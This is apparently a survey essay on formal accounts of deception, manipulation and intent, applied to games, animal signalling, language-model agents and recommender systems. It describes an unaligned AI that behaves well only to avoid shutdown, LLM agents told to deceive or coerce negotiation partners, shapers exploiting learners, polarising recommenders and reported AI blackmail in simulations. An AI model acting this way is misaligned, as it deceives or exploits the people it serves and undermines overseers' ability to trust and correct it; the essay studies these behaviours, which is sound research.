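A shop can benefit even if only some of its customers are credulous. If 20 of the 100 are, and the rest ignore the assistant, it sells 20 laptops, 14 of them to people the laptop doesn't suit. Nobody could tell from total sales that these buyers reasoned badly, because 20 is well below 60. Their bad reasoning can be detected from their later experience, because the laptop suits only 30% of them, whereas it would suit at least half of any large group of buyers who reasoned correctly.

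### Building trust and then exploiting it

*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) shows that people who don't believe everything they hear can still be deceived if their knowledge of an opponent's strategy is correct but coarse. For example, a player may know how often his opponent does something overall, but not when she does it. He adopts the simplest theory that fits what he knows and responds to it as well as he can. The result is still a kind of equilibrium, because everything the players know about each other is true and none of them sees a way to do better.

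Sobel works through one of their examples using only a table of payoffs. The table fits the story of a client who takes two deliveries from the same supplier. Half of suppliers are simple and always deliver good work, while the other half are strategic. For each delivery, the client decides whether to inspect the work or trust the supplier, and the supplier gains whatever the client loses.

| Supplier's gain | Client inspects | Client trusts |
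|---|---|---|
| Good work | 5 | 3 |
| Bad work | 0 | 7 |

The client knows that simple suppliers always deliver good work and that strategic ones do so half the time. Both facts are true. He doesn't know that strategic suppliers deliver good work first and bad work second. He inspects the first delivery, finds that it is good, and concludes:

P(simple | good work) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

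He therefore expects the second delivery to be good with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If that probability were right, trusting would cost him 3.67 on average and inspecting 4.17, so he trusts her. A strategic supplier now delivers bad work and gains 7, which brings her total to 12. If she had delivered bad work first, she would have gained nothing from it, and then at most 5 from a client who kept inspecting.

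In fact, every supplier delivers good work first, so the first delivery provides no information. The second is good with probability 1/2, so trusting costs 5 on average and inspecting only 2.5.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect this mistake with the fundamental attribution error in social psychology, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character when the situation explains it better. The client treats good work as a sign of a good supplier, although any supplier would have done good work at that point. Sobel notes that the game leaves no room for deception if both players are fully rational. The client's error is easy to make, though, and good conduct on average is weak evidence about an agent that can tell when good conduct is to its advantage.

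### Reading beliefs off behaviour

Applying Sobel's definition requires knowing the listener's probabilities, which are hard to measure in people and harder to attribute to machines. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) instead infers beliefs from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game in which arrows show which events and decisions affect which others. An analyst can add an arrow that lets an agent observe something new and then work out what the agent would do.

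Ward and colleagues start from a philosophical definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. In their version, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. Agent S deceives target T about a claim if:

- S intends to bring about T's decision, meaning roughly that this is why S acts as it does;
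- T believes the claim, and the claim is false;
- S does not believe the claim.

In their main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It holds its ground or retreats, and an attacker who sees this decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for holding when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, the defender always holds its ground and the attacker attacks only after a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 by holding, but would get only 1 by retreating.

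The attacker would attack if it knew that the defender was weak, but not if it knew that the defender was strong. In this equilibrium it never attacks, so by the behavioural test it always believes that the defender is strong. In the 10% of cases where this belief is false, the weak defender has deceived it.

The conditions exclude two kinds of honest mistake. If one submarine correctly signals a minefield's position to another but noise garbles the message, the sender did not intend the resulting false belief. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in believes his own call.

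A drawback of the behavioural test is that it turns degrees of belief into a yes or a no. The attacker may know that there is a 10% chance that the defender is weak, and still count as believing that the defender is strong. A customer who buys a laptop when he is exactly 50% sure that it suits him counts as believing that it does. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise, and that behaviour may not settle what an agent believes or intends. Oddly, because the defender holds its ground whatever its type, it doesn't count as believing that it is strong even when it is strong and knows it.

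An earlier paper, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), defines only an incentive to deceive, without referring to belief or intention. Roughly, an agent has this incentive in equilibrium if it gains by influencing the target's decision, and if letting the target see the relevant fact would both remove that influence and change the decision.

In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with its human overseer's preferences. An aligned system gains 1 by helping people and loses 1 by not helping, while an unaligned system loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. Either kind gains 10 if it keeps running and loses 10 if the overseer shuts it down. If only aligned systems helped, the overseer would shut down any system that didn't. Under that policy, an unaligned system gets 9 by helping and −9 by not helping,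 so it helps too. In the resulting equilibrium, both kinds of system help and the overseer shuts neither down.

### Manipulation as hidden use of a victim

Neither Sobel nor Ward and colleagues require the target to be unaware that someone is trying to influence him. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, make this essential to manipulation. On their definition, a manipulator deliberately uses a victim as an instrument and makes sure to conceal this from the victim. "BIAT" stands for "bringing it about that". If D(X) means that the manipulator deliberately brings it about that X, the basic form of manipulation is

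D(the victim does A, and the victim doesn't know that D(the victim does A)).

The word "deliberately" excludes side effects. Someone who crashes a car to claim the insurance, and kills a person, deliberately caused the crash but not the death. The definition also has a negative form, in which the manipulator secretly prevents the victim from doing something. For example, a hacker might cut a computer off from its network without the computer detecting the attack.

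The logic distinguishes manipulation from coercion and from open influence. A robber with a gun coerces his victim, and his threat works only if the victim knows about it. An advertiser who openly tries to sell something influences buyers, but one who uses subliminal images manipulates them. In the paper's worked example, an online seller tells a customer that she can trust him and is free to check his claims for herself. He says this so that she will trust him and buy, and she can't distinguish him from a seller who has no such plan. This counts as manipulation even if the product is as good as he says.

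Conversely, someone can deceive a target without manipulating him in this sense. Customers may know that the shop's assistant is trying to sell them the laptop and still believe its false claims about it. The assistant deceives them about the laptop without hiding its attempt to make a sale. Many people would still call this manipulative, so Leturc and Bonnet's condition is probably narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word.

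### Three hard cases

The definitions come apart when applied to a bluff, a misleading truth and an exaggeration that everyone sees through.

| Case | Sobel | Ward and colleagues (2023) | Leturc and Bonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poker player with a weak hand bets heavily, and her opponent folds a better one | Deceptive and damaging, but not a lie | Deception | Manipulation |
| The assistant truthfully says that nobody has ever returned this laptop, which arrived in the shop this morning, and a customer buys one that doesn't suit him | Deceptive and damaging, but not a lie | Deception | Manipulation only if it hides its attempt to sell |
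| A referee overstates a candidate's ability by one grade, and the employer subtracts it | A lie, but neither deceptive nor damaging | Not deception | Not manipulation |

A poker bet has no accepted meaning, so it can't be a lie. Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive act that the sender would not have chosen if the other side had known what she knew. A bluff can work without convincing the opponent. If a player's bet equals the pot, calling is profitable on average only if the chance that she is bluffing is above one in three, so her opponent may fold while thinking that there is a 30% chance of a bluff. By the behavioural test, he still believes that her hand is strong. The bluff also fits Leturc and Bonnet's formula, because he can't tell whether she wants him to fold or to call, and she relies on this. But people who play poker accept that others will bluff, so an act can be both deceptive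 and manipulative by these definitions without wronging anyone.

The remark about returns shows why a rule against false statements is a weak protection. The assistant could have given the customer a more accurate belief by adding that the laptops had only just arrived.

An inflated reference is harmless only if the employer discounts it by the right amount. Employers usually know how much referees exaggerate on average, but not how much a particular referee does. If a referee overstates a candidate by two grades and the employer subtracts only one, the employer is deceived into rating the candidate a grade too high.

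### Deception without intention

A definition of deception that requires intention is hard to apply to animals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, though a firefly presumably has no intentions about what others believe. Many of them define deception without reference to intention, as a signal that misleads the receiver and benefits the sender. The philosopher Brian Skyrms made this definition precise in 2010. He calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one, and deceptive if it also systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

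Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea but argue that Skyrms's version counts far too many signals as misleading. In their first counterexample, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although one of them is empty. By Skyrms's test you have been misled, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis would count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

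Fallis and Lewis's second objection is to Skyrms's measure of the sender's benefit, which compares what she gets with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. In their example game, a sender gets 4 by misleading the receiver and would get 0 if he knew the truth, so she benefits by this measure. But she could get 12 by sending a message that gives him no information, so she has no reason to keep misleading him and may have done it by accident. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the benefit must explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. For example, the signal may be part of an equilibrium, or evolution may be making it more common. They also drop the requirement that the receiver be worse off, because people often deceive someone for that person's own good.

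This repair has the awkward consequence that predatory fireflies stop deceiving males once the males adapt to the imitated mating flash. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on an online forum, gives numbers for a similar case. An area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. When predators first imitate the flash, a male that sees one is sure that he has found a mate, and is misled. Suppose males then adapt and respond as if they knew the real odds. A flash now raises the probability of a mate to 2/3 and that of a predator to 1/3. If a predator sent the flash, it has doubled the probability of the true state, that a predator is present. Fallis and Lewis accept that the imitation is then no longer deceptive, only "sneaky".

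A comment on the essay suggests that this verdict depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose that 49% of people are good and honest, 49% are evil and honest, and 2% are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. The probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, but the probability that he is evil falls from 51% to about 4%. If he is an evil liar, your belief about whether he is one has become slightly more accurate, but your belief about whether he is evil has become much less accurate. Similarly, a predator's flash makes the male firefly think that a mate is more likely when there is none.

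Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply that deception should be defined by function rather than by probabilities or payoffs. They hold that a trait is deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation in another organism by partly copying something else. Under this definition, merely hiding the truth isn't deception. The predator's flash has the function of making the male represent a mate, and no mate is there, so it deceives him however well males have adapted to the odds. The function comes from natural selection in fireflies, and may come from intentions in human speech.

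Their definition also covers the double bluff, which anyone who looks for deception only in false messages would miss. Suppose you distrust me, and I truthfully tell you that a road is dangerous so that you will falsely believe it is safe. Artiga and Paternotte think game theorists tend to miss what matters here because the players in their models usually have payoffs and strategies but no representations of the world.

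This approach requires a theory of what a firefly represents, and Artiga and Paternotte leave the choice of theory open. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett have proposed that a signal means whatever it conveys in situations where sender and receiver have a common interest, and the forum essay adopts this answer. On this view, the flash means that a mate is present, because mates use it to find each other, and a predator that sends it exploits that meaning. Fallis and Lewis have since changed their verdict. *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers their new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

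*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the functional approach to people, arguing that some human behaviour is deceptive because its function is to mislead, even if nobody intended it to. If the approach extends to machines, a language model deceives its users when it gives misleading answers because training rewarded such answers for misleading people, whether or not the model has intentions.

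## Influence through incentives, threats and learning

A shop that holds back a customer's old laptop until he buys a new one influences him by making refusal worse for him. An agent can also influence a target that learns from experience, as many AI systems do, by controlling which of the target's choices are rewarded.

### Threats and commitment

A threat works only if the target expects the influencer to carry it out. Suppose a shop threatens to keep a customer's laptop unless he buys a new one he doesn't want. The sale is worth 3 to the shop. Buying would leave the customer 2 worse off, and losing his old laptop would leave him 5 worse off. If he refuses and the shop keeps his laptop, he files a complaint and the shop loses 1. If the shop returns the laptop, it loses nothing. Once he has refused, the shop does better by returning the laptop, so a customer who works this out will refuse.

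Now suppose the owner has programmed the shop's AI assistant to release repaired laptops only to people who have bought something, and nobody at the counter can override it. If the customer knows this, he buys, because he would lose 2 by buying and 5 by refusing. The shop loses nothing by making the threat, since it never has to carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made famous the idea that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of her own options, as long as the other side knows that she has. Software makes such commitments easy because a program can keep following a rule after the rule has stopped benefiting its owner.

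### Extortion in a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. When the same two people play many rounds, each can respond to what the other did before. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, which leads to equal scores.

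Theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unequal split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a whole family of strategies that do. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. In one example, she cooperates with probability

- 11/13 if both players cooperated;
- 1/2 if she cooperated and he defected;
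- 7/26 if she defected and he cooperated;
- 0 if both defected.

Over many rounds, these four numbers enforce a fixed relation between the average scores, whatever he does:

her score − 1 = 3 × (his score − 1).

The 1 is what each player would get if both always defected, and the 3 is the "extortion factor", which means her gain above that level is three times his.

If he always cooperates and she cooperates in a fraction a of rounds, then a = (11/13)a + (7/26)(1 − a), so a = 7/11. When she cooperates, each gets 3. When she defects, she gets 5 and he gets 0. He therefore averages 1.91 per round and she averages 3.73. The same method gives her scores against other opponents.

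| How often he cooperates | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

He can raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much, and he does best by always cooperating. Both remain true even if he knows her four probabilities. Press and Dyson also simulated opponents who knew nothing about her strategy and made small changes that raised their own scores. With an extortion factor of 5, all of them reached the highest score open to them, 1.59, which gave her 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. As the factor grows, his best score falls towards 1 and he has less and less reason to cooperate, which limits how greedy she can be.

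Other strategies in the family let her set his average score at any value from 1 to 3, regardless of how he plays. By slowly changing that value, she could in effect train him, rewarding him for almost anything, such as an arbitrary pattern in his last 1,000 moves.

### When extortion fails

The victim can refuse by always defecting, which lowers his own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. She may respond by offering a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if she might change her strategy. If she has fixed it and "gone to lunch", as they put it, he lowers his own payoff with no chance of a better split.

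People may give in to extortion more readily when it comes from a machine. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. The extortionate program outscored a generous one when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer. In more than half of its games, the extortionate program averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given it.

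Extortion also fails when extortioners meet. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that they average only 1 point per round each, since neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected. They make a similar point about a strategy that holds every opponent to an average of 2. This strategy scores 2.45 against "Pavlov", which repeats a move that went well and switches after one that went badly, while Pavlov scores 2. But it gets only 2 against its own kind, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. Pavlov therefore loses every match against this strategy but still drives it to extinction in a population where high-scoring strategies spread.

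*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) likewise reports that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that extortion has better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. Companies' negotiating software and the customers it deals with would also be separate populations.

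### Shaping what another agent learns

Press and Dyson's extortioner fixes her strategy and waits for her opponent to adapt. In opponent shaping, an agent predicts how another agent will learn from its moves and takes this into account when choosing them. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, LOLA.

An ordinary or "naive" learner keeps adjusting its strategy in whatever direction would raise its own payoff, as though the other agent's strategy were fixed. Two such learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A LOLA agent instead assumes that the other agent is about to make one of these adjustments, and tries to do well after it. It adjusts its own strategy to increase

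V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs, and η is the size of the other agent's learning step. A naive learner would increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The extra term matters because the LOLA agent's strategy affects which actions raise the other agent's payoff. If the LOLA agent cooperates only with agents that have just cooperated, the other agent gets a higher payoff by cooperating and learns to do so.

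Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defected, it got 0 and the other got −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner did worse than the agent shaping it, but better than it did with another naive learner.

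LOLA has to know or estimate the other agent's strategy and learning rule, and it looks only one learning step ahead. This could lead to an arms race, with each agent trying to anticipate the other's anticipation. Foerster and colleagues found little benefit in going further: an agent designed to anticipate a LOLA learner's next step averaged −1.17 against that learner, worse than the −1.04 it would have got by using LOLA itself.

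### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether language models can shape each other's learning. They used two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, each of which chose its moves by producing a single letter. They trained one copy, the naive learner, after every 20-round game to increase its score in that game. They trained the other, the shaper, only after every five games, to increase its total score across all five. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could track how the learner was changing. They call this method ShapeLLM.

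The games included the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, matching pennies and chicken. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both do terribly if neither swerves. Garcia Segura and colleagues also ran a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome, but left the learner's payoffs unchanged.

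| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, changed payoff | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The learner's score of 0.10 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is worse than anything Press and Dyson's extortioner could impose on an opponent who plays well. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so the learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner went on cooperating, and finally reduced it further. A learner that has almost stopped defecting seldom finds out what it would score by defecting, which may be why this one never recovered. In matching pennies, the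 learner could have averaged 0 by choosing at random.

In Chicken, by contrast, the learner's score of about 1 is the best available against a driver who never swerves. The shaper therefore won by commitment, much as the repair shop did.

Giving a naive learner a summary of the current game did not turn it into a shaper, so the longer training horizon seems to matter. But these results come from one very small model choosing between two letters, and it is unclear how far they apply to large models that can talk to each other.

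Shaping can also work without changing the target's weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against many randomly chosen strategies until it could infer its opponent's strategy and adapt within a single 100-round game. They then froze the model's weights and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. When they trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became cooperative. Agents that adapt can give way to each other's pressure, whereas Adami and Hintze's extortioners have fixed strategies and stay stuck at a payoff of 1 each.

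Ordinary training may make models worse partners. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models to maximise their own rewards in three games of this kind, and the models consistently became greedy. Greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that was too ready to cooperate. Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which reinforces moves that help the other agent if the agent's own recent results have been good, and discourages those moves if its results have been bad. Agents trained this way cooperated with each other, and a greedy learner that trained against one of them could not exploit it.

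### Steering other people's learning agents

Advertisers use software that learns how to bid for them in repeated auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), Kolumbus and Nisan found that users often benefit from misreporting what they want to their own software, because a false report can change what a rival's software learns.

In one of their examples, given here in rounder numbers, two firms have agents that decide how much to produce. The price is 120 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 60 to make. If both firms report this cost honestly to their agents, each agent learns to produce 20 units. The price is then 80 and each firm earns 400. If the first firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs only 45, that agent produces 30 units and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 15. The price falls to 75. Since a unit still costs 60 to make, the first firm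 earns 15 on each of its 30 units, or 450 in total, while its rival earns 225.

The first firm has misled only its own software, which commits the firm to overproducing. The rival's agent has not been lied to and responds correctly to the quantities it observes. But the rival has the same incentive to mislead its own software. When each firm's report is the best response to the other's, both report 48, produce 24 units and earn 288, less than if both had been honest. Their customers benefit because the price drops from 80 to 72. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both users do better than they would by reporting honestly.

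A player can gain by misreporting its payoffs to a rival. *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) describes a game in which two honest players get 1 each. One player can announce false payoffs that lead the other to expect a different move, and then gets 2 while the other gets 0. This is deception because it depends on the other player's false belief about what the first one wants.

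### Lies and threats in a negotiation

Smith and colleagues compared deception, threats and persuasion in a more realistic setting, in which two language-model agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. One agent, the influencer, scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no deal. Smith and colleagues told the influencer to negotiate fairly in the baseline runs and to use one kind of influence in each of the others. For coercion, they also gave it tools for pressuring the other agent.

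| Instruction | Preferred slot | No deal | Average score, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | – | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The last column shows what the average would be if every run that ended in neither the preferred slot nor a breakdown had ended in an acceptable slot. Deception raised the influencer's actual average by nearly 0.3. Persuasion and coercion also won the preferred slot far more often than fair negotiation did, but breakdowns offset most of the benefit. Many breakdowns happened when the target, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise and the influencer held out for more, which left both users without a meeting. The coercion runs had a limit of 8 turns instead of 12, so some of them might have ended in a deal with more time.

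The agents that refused to concede were like a player who rejects an ultimatum. A target can resist a threat or a stubborn demand because it can see the pressure, but it has no such reason to resist a false claim that it accepts. In Smith and colleagues' tests with AI reviewers, deception also had the largest effect and coercion the smallest. Threats by AI systems are still a practical concern, since language models have resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces.

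### Which of these are manipulation?

All of these cases involve desired-state influence, so they all count as manipulation in Franke and van Rooij's broad sense. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn of an agent that manipulates how others learn "for unilateral advantage", but describe shaping that leads to cooperation as beneficial. By this narrower standard, the same training method produces manipulation in one version of the prisoner's dilemma but not the other, because of a single change to the shaper's payoffs.

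Leturc and Bonnet's definition of manipulation depends on concealment, which fits shaping badly. A naive learner treats other agents as part of its surroundings, so it can't know that one of them is steering it, and the shaper doesn't have to hide anything. If a manipulator must cause its victim's ignorance, then even the shaper that held its partner to 0.10 did not manipulate it. But if taking advantage of ignorance is enough, then leading a naive learner to hunt stag is also manipulation, even though the learner's score triples.

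A more useful test may be whether the influence would still work on a target that understood it and could respond sensibly. The repair shop's threat would still work, and so would extortion by someone who can't back down. Shaping in the stag hunt would too, because a learner that understood the plan would have good reason to go along with it. But in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a learner that understood the shaping would defect and get at least 1. The shaper succeeded there only by exploiting a weakness in how the learner learns, and this comes close to bypassing the learner's reasoning, insofar as such a simple system reasons at all.

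Passing this test doesn't make influence acceptable. The shop's customer understands the threat completely, but the shop still wrongs him by coercing him. The test is also hard to apply outside games with known payoffs, as is the 60-laptop limit.

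## Why a trained system may come to influence people

The shaper in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to exploit its partner, without being instructed to, because doing so raised its score. Training can reward an AI system for influencing people in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase its reward during training. It has intent if it pursues that influence systematically, as though it had planned to. Covertness is how unaware people are of the influence, and harm is how much worse off it leaves them. Both matter mainly for judging whether the influence is wrong.

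Even without an incentive to manipulate, a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages. But Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and a developer can look for incentives before training a system.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of what a system can affect and what it gets rewarded for. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node: the system's decision, its reward, and everything else that matters in the situation. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow into the decision shows what the system knows when it decides.

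One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns reward when he clicks. Two routes lead from its decision to its reward:

- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the recommender to earn reward directly, by showing posts that suit the user's interests. It could also earn reward indirectly, by changing the user's state. If emotional people click more predictably, for example, the recommender could earn more reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

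Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. The recommender has one over the user's opinions if, whichever optimal policy it follows, some alternative choice of posts d gives

expected clicks (with the opinions that d would have produced) ≠ expected clicks (with the opinions he actually has).

On the left-hand side, the user sees the posts the recommender chose but has the opinions he would have formed after seeing d. This isolates the part of the reward that comes from changing his opinions.

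They prove that a diagram rules out such an incentive over something, whatever the numbers are, unless a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. If there is such a path, the incentive exists for at least some numbers, but the diagram can't show how strong it is. Drawing the diagram correctly can also be hard. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may not distinguish a person's beliefs from his preferences as the diagram does.

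### A recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies this analysis to news feeds that learn to maximise engagement over many recommendations. These systems usually record what a user clicked and contain no explicit model of her opinions. Their recommendations can still change her opinions, which affect what she clicks next.

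Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether a learning algorithm would find this path. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article she is shown raises her chance of clicking left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. This effect is a greatly simplified version of research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

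If the recommender showed her only left-wing articles, it could expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If seven right-wing articles were enough to bring her to the limit, showing those first would earn about 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 18 clicks.

The algorithm learned a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter showing her mostly articles from the other side, and the rest showing her articles she now agreed with more strongly. It did the same to users whose profiles had not appeared in training. It did not try to polarise centrists, whose preferences it could not change.

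Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation is evidence that an algorithm can discover such an effect, but not that real feeds polarise people this way. They also found that a crude strategy of recommending ten articles at random and then sticking with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Even so, the algorithm learned the polarising strategy each time they repeated the training.

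A system with an incentive to influence people need not act on it. Carroll and colleagues mention too little data, too little training and limited capacity as possible reasons. A system may also settle on a strategy that is good but not the best. The time horizon matters too, since no recommender can get someone addicted with a single post. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish having the incentive from exploiting it. A recommender exploits the incentive if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations could not change preferences.

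### What a machine intends

Intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. To compare the main definitions, suppose the shop's assistant receives a reward of 1 for each expensive laptop it sells. Of 100 customers, 30 would buy after an honest answer. Another 20 would buy if the assistant falsely told them that the last one was about to sell, and they would overdraw their bank accounts to pay for it. The assistant makes the false claim to everyone and sells 50 laptops.

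*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) assumes an agent that maximises its expected payoff. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. The assistant therefore intends to affect sales, because it would have no reason to make the claim if the claim didn't affect them. It doesn't intend the overdrafts, because it would make the claim even if nobody went overdrawn.

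*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law. In Carroll and colleagues' summary of its most basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The assistant's sales meet these conditions. It is less clear whether the customers' false belief does, because the assistant observes purchases but not beliefs. However, Ashton also holds that anyone who intends an end intends the steps necessary to reach it, which would include the false belief if the sales depended on it.

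Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask whether another action would have been just as good if it had been certain to produce the same outcome. An agent intends outcome o by doing a if, for some alternative a′,

expected reward of a ≤ expected reward of a′ when o is guaranteed.

An honest answer would also earn 50 if the 20 extra customers were certain to buy anyway, or if they were certain to believe that the last laptop was about to sell, so the assistant intends both the sales and the false belief. An honest answer would still earn only 30 if they were certain to go overdrawn but not to buy, so the overdrafts are a side effect. The full definition also excludes anything unnecessary to the explanation, so the assistant does not intentionally cause the 30 sales it would have made honestly.

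These definitions differ on outcomes that an agent wants but can't influence. Suppose a few customers always buy two laptops because their employers have ordered two. According to Ward and colleagues, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count a particular outcome as intended only if it is the best one possible. The assistant would then intend the double sales, which it can't affect, and not the single sales that it lied to get. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, it intends the single sales and not the double sales, which seems right.

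They also disagree about the overdrafts. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that under a narrow definition, unacceptable outcomes can pass as unintended side effects. In criminal law, someone obliquely intends consequences that they don't want but know are almost certain, such as the deaths of the passengers when a man blows up a plane to collect the insurance. If the assistant foresees that these 20 customers will almost certainly go overdrawn, it obliquely intends the overdrafts. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude oblique intent because they want to capture an agent's reasons for acting.

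A weaker standard may suit trained systems better. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how she achieves it. Ashton notes that small risks add up when software repeats an action many times. If a sales technique has a 0.1% chance of seriously harming a customer, an assistant that uses it on 1,000 customers has a 63% chance of seriously harming at least one.

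### Testing for intent

All three definitions refer to what a system foresees or values, which is hard to determine from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore also propose a behavioural test, which checks whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. If the shop's assistant stops mentioning the last laptop once it learns that the customer has already paid, it was probably making the claim to get the sale.

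One test used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin. The change suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get him to call for help.

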